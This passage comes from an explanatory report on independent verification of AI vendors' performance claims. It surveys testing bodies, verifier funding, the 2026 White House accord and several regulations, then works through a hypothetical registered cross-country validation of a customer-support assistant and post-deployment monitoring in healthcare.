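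NIST tests only the software. A poor camera, bad lighting or a careless operator could make the results in an airport or police station much worse. Developers also decide whether to take part and which version to send, so the version NIST tests may not be the one a customer buys.

The method would be harder to use with chatbots. A face recognition developer can send NIST a program to run, although Amazon, whose face recognition service runs in the cloud, did not take part in the 2019 test. Most chatbot vendors keep their models on their own servers, so they would receive each secret question and could save it and train on it. A government tester could write new questions for every round, or require vendors to install a copy of the model on government computers. Installing a copy would protect the questions better, but vendors would probably resist it, and the copy might lack the search tools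 and safeguards of the real product.

### Licensed verification organisations

Several US states and members of Congress want a new kind of tester called independent verification organisations, licensed groups of experts that would check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues set out how such organisations could work, whom they should serve and who should pay. Their own employers work in AI evaluation and might gain from a larger market for it.

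They want any finding to apply only to the version, users and conditions that the organisation examined. A favourable finding about a bank's assistant in Britain would not cover its use in Japan, or a new model under the same product name. They would also exempt many uses, so a company might need an outside check for a model that screens job applicants but not for the same model when it drafts emails.

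Before testing, the verifier would write a plan stating the question, the system version, the people affected and the evidence needed. If the vendor objected to a request for data, it could offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make the final decision. If the evidence were still missing, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Without this provision, a vendor would have an incentive to withhold damaging records.

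The deployer may also need the vendor's cooperation. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about its algorithm. The agency could not give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which hindered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information when a verifier examines a customer's system.

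The vendor and the body that licenses verifiers would see the whole report, while a bank using the system would see only the parts about its own use. The public would get a short statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and the limits. This would protect trade secrets, but an outsider couldn't repeat the test from the public statement alone.

### Who should pay the verifier?

Kalkar and colleagues think it is dangerous to let companies choose and pay their own evaluators. They compare the practice to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid rating agencies to judge the safety of their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings. The agencies had official government status, so a licence alone doesn't make a paid evaluator independent.

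One proposed solution is a compulsory fund. AI companies would pay fees into it based on their size and the work involved, and a separate administrator would choose the verifier and pay for the test. Part of the money would go to repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original verifier could block. The US already uses similar compulsory fees to fund the board that oversees auditors of public companies.

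The fund would stop the vendor from seeking out a lenient verifier, but it wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and that many of them share social circles and ideas with the developers' staff. They recommend that nobody evaluate a company in which they or their close family own shares, and that verifiers not sell advice to the companies they check. These rules would reduce financial conflicts, but not the assumptions that evaluators and developers share about which risks matter.

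The system would also need many institutions that barely exist, to license the verifiers, certify their staff, set standards, establish which test methods work and settle disputes. That might be justified for a tool that decides who gets medical care, but it would be excessive for a shop's returns assistant. Desai, too, warns that smaller developers may be unable to take part if assessments are very expensive.

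The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But people disagree about which risks matter most, and it is still very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to know, so an independent organisation with a bad test will still produce a bad result.

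The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Connecticut's new pilot programme may test the concern about protecting companies. The state can approve up to five verifiers, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This is a reasonable reward for taking part if the checks are rigorous, but if they are weak, it could make it harder for an injured customer to win.

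For now, most of these arrangements are optional. A California law from September 2026 lets organisations become officially recognised verifiers, but it doesn't require any AI company to use one.

### The White House accord

The best-known recent promise of outside checks is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

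*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's main provisions. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether the controls work. A committee of its board will then evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. The text adds that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

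The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

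The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no results a year later.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions open. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification. Desai welcomes the commitment but objects that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

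Desai's objection seems right, and the accord leaves other parts of independence unsettled too. The companies hire their own auditors, and the reports go to their own boards. The audits also concern safety controls, so even an excellent, published audit probably wouldn't tell a bank whether its assistant answers 95% of questions correctly.

### Having evidence, disclosing it and allowing tests

Laws about evidence vary in how much they help an outsider check a vendor's claims. A law may require the vendor to have evidence, which a regulator can then demand, but the vendor can fully comply while every customer remains unable to check the claims. A law may also require the vendor to disclose its evidence to customers or the public, or to let somebody else run a test.

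| Rule | Have evidence | Disclose it | Allow outside tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's Workado order | Yes, each time the company makes a claim | To the FTC on request | No | Issued in August 2025, for at least 20 years |
| US federal memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Agencies must test high-impact AI before use | Agencies publish lists of their AI uses | Yes, by the agency that buys the system | Issued in April 2025 |
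| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Accuracy figures go to deployers | Usually only by authorities | Originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed |
| Illinois SB 315 | On catastrophic risks | Developers must publish a safety framework | Yes, by an annual auditor | Audits start in 2028 |

### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* requires the company, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, to have "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes or repeats a claim about how well such a product works. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, so a good test from two years ago might not support today's advertisement if the detector or the AI models whose text it has to recognise have changed since.

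Workado must also keep the records behind its evidence, including the test data, the reasons for the chosen measures, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, and an explanation of why the data suit the product's expected use. It must keep studies and complaints that cast doubt on its claims too. An outside researcher would want almost exactly these records, but Workado has to show them only to the FTC.

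Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to submit its detector for independent testing. The second group also asked for the company to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC agreed that independent testing can be part of the evidence, but declined both requests because it thought the order already dealt with the alleged conduct.

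The order binds only Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it covers only products that detect AI-made content. Other US vendors must still obey the general ban on deceptive advertising, and the FTC has long expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it. But most vendors have no specific list of records they must keep, so an investigator may find much less evidence when a claim is challenged.

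### Public buyers, high-risk systems and audits

The two US federal memos give more weight to testing. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI, including "high-impact" systems that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use, and keep monitoring it afterwards. An agency that can't see the vendor's model or data must test the system another way, such as by sending its own questions and examining the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, though officials can grant waivers.

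M-25-22, which covers purchases, requires contract terms that let agencies keep testing and monitoring high-impact systems. Agencies gain this right as customers. The memos don't extend it to universities or journalists, and a bank that wants the same right has to negotiate for it.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about accuracy and data. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, vendors must include instructions that tell deployers how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. The data they use to develop and test the system must be sufficiently representative of the people it is meant for. Vendors must also take account of the geographical and behavioural setting where customers will use it. A vendor that tested a hiring tool only on French applicants would therefore have trouble justifying its sale in Finland.

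But most vendors of these high-risk systems can assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. National authorities can demand documents and data, but rival companies and researchers have no general right to test the products. Many ordinary products, such as a shop's support assistant, don't count as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission later proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

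Illinois goes further than the EU in requiring an outside examiner, but for a much narrower purpose. From 2028, the largest AI developers must have an annual audit by competent people who are financially independent of them. Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits of how the developers assess catastrophic risks. The auditor would have no reason to check whether a developer's assistant answers a bank's customers correctly, so the developer could pass every year even if the assistant gave half of those customers the wrong answer.

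## How would a sound validation be carried out?

A hypothetical vendor sells a customer-support assistant to online shops and has logged 2 million conversations, 88% of them from the United States and Britain. An automated judge marks 94% of the conversations as resolved. The vendor claims the assistant works equally well in Brazil, Nigeria and Japan.

The logs can't support this claim, because the 94% figure could be correct even if results were much worse in three countries that supplied few of the conversations. The vendor therefore asks a university team to run a new test, and agrees that the team will hold the data and publish the result. The team's steps resemble those in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) for medical models, which range from assembling a good dataset to judging whether the model is useful.

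### A claim that can fail

No test can prove that the assistant works "equally well", because no sample is large enough to rule out a tiny difference. Small tests often miss large differences too, so finding no statistically significant difference between two countries doesn't show that they are equal. With 50 conversations from each country, the vendor would miss a true gap between 85% and 75% about three times in four.

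The team instead asks shops how large a gap they would tolerate, and the vendor has to show that the real gap is smaller. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. The shops settle on 5 percentage points. That is fairly generous, since an assistant that fails 15% of customers at home could fail 20% elsewhere, which is a third more. The new claim reads:

"From March to May, version 6.2 of the assistant resolves customers' questions in Brazil, Nigeria and Japan at a rate no more than 5 percentage points below its rate in the United States and Britain."

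Each country has to pass separately, so a good result in Brazil can't make up for a bad one in Nigeria.

For those three months the vendor freezes version 6.2, including the underlying model, its instructions, the search tool and the settings. If the version needs an urgent security fix, the team notes the date and reports the conversations before and after the fix separately. The 2 million old conversations came from earlier versions, so the team uses them only for planning.

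### Choosing the outcome with local people

The vendor's judge counted a conversation as resolved if the last reply seemed to answer the question. The team asks customers and support staff in each country what they would count as resolved. Brazilian customers say that a refund isn't settled until the money arrives. Nigerian customers say that mobile connections often drop, so the team shouldn't assume that a customer who stops replying is satisfied.

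The team then writes one definition for all the countries. A conversation is resolved if the assistant said nothing seriously false and, within seven days, the customer received what the shop's policy promises without having to contact the shop again about the same problem. Each country can add its own measures, such as whether replies in Japanese use the right level of formality. The team reports these separately and does not compare them between countries.

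*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for discussions in which local experts describe who will use the system, what good performance means, and which features of a test case stay fixed or vary. The experts also supply realistic examples. Six social workers who support US schools found missing factors and ambiguous categories in a draft of the template, and revised it until they agreed on every part.

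Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* that the communities a medical AI system affects should have real authority over how it is evaluated and whether it is deployed, rather than only being consulted. They cite a review of 10,880 publications on healthcare AI, of which only 21 reported any community involvement. A few workshops are probably enough for a shop's AI assistant, but patients have a much stronger case for a say in the decision.

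### Registering the plan and choosing the sample

Before collecting any data, the team posts its plan on a public registry that records the date. The plan states the claim, the margin, the definition of "resolved", the sample size, the rules for abandoned conversations, the calculation that decides the result and a publication date. The team can still change the plan, but readers can see what it changed and when. Without a registered plan, the vendor could press for a ten-point margin after seeing a bad result.

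For each group, the number of conversations needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

- d is the margin, here 0.05.
- p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates at home and in the new country. People read 100 home conversations in a pilot and judged 85 resolved, so the team uses 0.85 for both.
- 1.645 sets the one-sided error at 5%. If a country is really 5 points worse, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck.
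- 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If there is really no gap, the country has an 80% chance of passing.

This gives 6.18 × 0.255 / 0.0025, or about 630. The team needs 630 conversations from each of the three countries and 630 from the United States and Britain combined, for a total of 2,520.

An assistant that truly worked equally well everywhere would pass in all three countries only about 51% of the time (0.8³). To raise that chance to 80%, the team would need up to 985 conversations per group. It decides to save the money and accept a higher risk of an inconclusive result.

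The team draws 700 users at random for each group, including people who gave up after one message, and takes one random conversation from each. It needs 630 conversations per group, but expects that it won't be able to match about a tenth of those it draws to the shops' payment and telephone records. Taking three conversations from each user might raise the number needed to about 760, because one person's conversations tend to be alike.

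### Local baselines and blind scoring

During the same months, the shops send 300 randomly chosen customers in each group to human agents instead of the assistant. Without this baseline, nobody could tell whether a low score in Nigeria came from a weak assistant or from problems that the human agents there couldn't solve either.

Two people from the relevant country read each conversation and the records of what happened afterwards. The team removes names and labels to hide whether a person or the assistant replied, though the style may sometimes give it away. A third rater settles disagreements. All the groups of raters also score the same 60 conversations in translation, to help the team check whether, for example, Japanese and American raters mean the same thing by "resolved".

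The team then compares the raters' verdicts with the automated judge's. The judge marked 94% of the home conversations and 93% of the Nigerian ones as resolved, while the raters marked 85% and 75%. The vendor's dashboard would therefore have shown almost no gap between the two groups. The team bases its result on the human verdicts and advises the vendor not to use the judge in Nigeria until it has corrected the judge's errors there.

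### One pass, one failure and one open question

For each country the team calculates the gap from the home rate and a 90% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus

1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/630 + p₂(1 − p₂)/630]

A country passes if the worst end of the interval is less than 5 points below home. It fails if the whole interval is more than 5 points below home. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

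| | Resolved by the assistant | Gap from home (90% interval) | Result | Resolved by local staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Britain | 536 of 630 (85.1%) | – | – | 88% |
| Brazil | 533 of 630 (84.6%) | 0.5 points worse (3.8 worse to 2.8 better) | Pass | 83% |
| Nigeria | 474 of 630 (75.2%) | 9.8 points worse (13.5 to 6.2 worse) | Fail | 76% |
| Japan | 517 of 630 (82.1%) | 3.0 points worse (6.4 worse to 0.4 better) | Inconclusive | 91% |

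The registered plan also called for results by language. In Nigeria, the assistant resolved 52 of 90 conversations in Nigerian Pidgin (58%) and 422 of 540 in English (78%). Nigeria would not have passed even if the vendor had excluded the Pidgin conversations, so language is only part of the problem.

Comparing the assistant with local staff can lead shops to a different conclusion. The assistant did about as well as Nigerian staff, so a Nigerian shop might still want it. In Japan it was 9 points behind the staff, a gap too large to attribute to chance, so a Japanese shop has more reason to hesitate, even though the test against the home rate was inconclusive.

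The vendor may now say that it tested the system in three countries, as long as it includes the results. For example, it could write: "In a registered test from March to May, version 6.2 resolved 85.1% of sampled conversations in the US and Britain. Our standard for each other country was a rate no more than 5 points lower. Brazil met it at 84.6%, Nigeria did not at 75.2%, and the result for Japan, 82.1%, was inconclusive."

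The vendor also may not keep adding Japanese conversations until it passes, because each extra check of the result is another chance to pass by luck. It can register a new test with a fresh sample. But if the true gap is 3 points, showing that it is under 5 would take about 4,250 conversations per group, so the vendor might do better to improve its Japanese replies first.

### When to repeat the test

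The result applies only to version 6.2 and the people who used it that spring. The vendor should write a rule for when that evidence is too old to rely on, before it has a reason to want a lenient one.

| What changed | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | Repeat the full test in every country the claim names |
| Instructions, help pages or search tools | Replay recent conversations through the new version and have local people score a sample; repeat the full test if the scores move |
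| New shops, kinds of user or languages | Test a sample from the new group |
| A monitoring alarm | Look for the cause, and repeat the full test if the fix changes the product or nobody finds one |
| Nothing obvious | Repeat the full test about once a year |

The yearly test is meant to catch drift, a gradual change in the users or their questions. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four medical models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. The models got gradually worse, most noticeably at one year. Support questions may change faster or slower than patients do, so a yearly test is only a starting point.

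Between full tests, the vendor can have local people score 100 random conversations a month in each country. Suppose the alarm for Brazil goes off when fewer than 78 of the 100 are resolved. If the true rate stays at 85%, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate falls to 75%, the alarm has about a 71% chance of going off in the first month and about a 92% chance of going off within two months.

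Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that need few labelled cases.

An alarm is of little use unless someone has already decided how to respond to it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes one procedure. If a model breaches a limit, the hospital tests it again in silent mode, where it runs on current patients but staff don't see its output. If the problem persists, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, adds that a hospital should decide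 in advance when to restrict or retire a tool, but presents this as a theme from the literature, not a proven checklist.

### Does every hospital need its own test?

Medical researchers disagree about whether repeated local tests should replace the usual single test on outside data. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) think they should, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Researchers often use whatever outside dataset is available rather than one that resembles the hospitals that will buy the model. A dataset also can't show whether a model is useful, because that depends on what local staff do with its predictions.

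Their example is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, because the patients, the care and the record-keeping differ so much. They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, run it in silent mode, and keep testing it after launch, which is how software companies already work.

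Youssef and colleagues would also let the hospital fine-tune the model on data from the silent period. A hospital that does this needs to test the model on new patients, because the model has already learned from the earlier ones. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) adds that retraining a medical device will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulator's review, but that any hospital can be expected to test one.

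Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) still defend external validation in *From bedside to bench*, calling it essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place where it was developed. But they agree that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change, and that no tool is ever "fully validated". Their position is closer to that of Youssef and colleagues than the title of the latter's paper suggests, because a hospital that tests a bought model on its own patients is doing external validation by the usual definition.

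The value of evidence from other hospitals is still disputed, but it at least helps a hospital decide which products to try. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes the sensible compromise of matching the validation to the intended use, as Sperrin and colleagues also advise. It suggests a silent trial as a step between tests on a hospital's own records and real use.

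The most serious practical objection to local validation is that many hospitals can't afford it. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, in which only 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals in rural or deprived areas did so less often. These hospitals can't assume that results from elsewhere will hold for their own patients. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a review in which 70 of 86 deep-learning algorithms did worse on outside data, about a quarter of them substantially.

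Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data, that vendors supply ready-made tools for local tests, and that governments pay for shared facilities. They also question whether a hospital that can't test a system safely should use it at all. That doubt seems right for a system that acts without a doctor's review. For other tools, refusing every untested system could deny small hospitals something better than their current practice, and a pooled test would be a reasonable substitute for a local one if the hospitals are alike.

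Testing after launch is also difficult because the model can change the outcomes it is tested against. If a model warns of sepsis and a doctor treats the patient in time, the patient may never develop it, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Bielick and colleagues cite a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on care made its predictions less accurate over time. A shop that uses AI for customer service can get around this by continuing to send some customers to human agents at random, but a hospital can seldom withhold a warning it believes to be useful.

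### What to report

A reader can judge a validation only if the report describes how the team did it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on AI evaluation and groups the recommended details into five stages. The right-hand column applies the stages to the invented vendor.

| Stage | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Design | The claim, the definition of "resolved", the people who helped write it, and the registered plan |
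| Before the test | The sampling method, margin, baseline and scoring rules, and whether the vendor could have trained on the test conversations |
| During the test | The version and settings, the dates, the number of lost conversations, and any departure from the plan |
| Life cycle | Who can see the data, and what would make the result out of date |
| Publication | Counts for every country and language, agreement between raters, who paid, and what another team would need to repeat the test |

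Reuel and colleagues also built a public tool that collects test results and flags missing information. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 AI models, mostly from standard benchmarks rather than real use. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

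The tool gathers much of this information automatically, so some of the missing details may exist in places it doesn't search. But the disagreements are a good reason to publish settings, because nobody can find out why two scores differ without knowing the settings. Reuel and colleagues accept partly completed cards, which makes the format easier for small companies to adopt. A buyer should still insist on a few items. For example, if the invented vendor left out the version or the sampling method, the 84.6% for Brazil would be almost useless to a Brazilian shop.

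### Cost, and when a cheaper check will do

The hypothetical test covers 2,520 conversations with the assistant and 1,200 with human agents. If two people each spend ten minutes on every conversation, the scoring takes 1,240 hours. At $40 an hour, that is about $50,000, not counting the workshops, the third raters and the university team's time.

Whether the full test is worth its cost depends on how many people a wrong claim would affect. If Nigerian shops handle 100,000 conversations a year, a ten-point gap means 10,000 more unsolved problems. At $5 each, these would cost $50,000 a year, as much as all the scoring. A vendor with 2,000 Nigerian conversations a year would lose only about $1,000 a year and could not justify the full test on these grounds.

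To spend less, the vendor could widen the margin from 5 points to 10. This would cut the sample to a quarter, about 158 conversations per group, but make the claim much weaker. If local raters are scarce, the team could score 1,260 conversations at home and only 420 in each new country without changing the total or the statistical power.

When mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a shop could ask one local person fluent in Portuguese to read 100 randomly chosen Portuguese conversations. At a success rate near 85%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. That is enough to discover that the assistant is failing badly in Portuguese, but not to claim that its success rate is within 5 points of the English version's.

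A vendor with no users in a country can have an AI model write test questions using Truong and colleagues' template. Social workers found questions made this way more realistic than those from a simpler method, though only six took part and each read just five examples from each method. The vendor can use such questions to find faults before launch, but not to estimate how often real customers will run into them.

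Awais and Rehman describe a minimum validation process for hospitals without data scientists. Staff compare the AI with radiologists on a representative set of local cases before launch, then track alerts, overrides and unexpected failures. Since experts can't review every scan, they could focus on known misses and cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. This is an efficient way to find faults, but estimating an error rate would also require a random sample of the other cases.

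Public agencies also have to decide how much to spend on evaluation. The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2025) calls for evaluations that are proportionate to the project and planned as early as possible. Stanford HAI's *A Blueprint for Evaluating AI in Public Administration* (2026), by Sutton, Lummis and Ho, sets out how agencies can evaluate AI tools for high-stakes public services.

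The same product can also move from low stakes to high. If a shop's staff approve every reply the assistant drafts, the shop can start with the 100-conversation check. It should run the full test before letting the assistant refuse refunds by itself.
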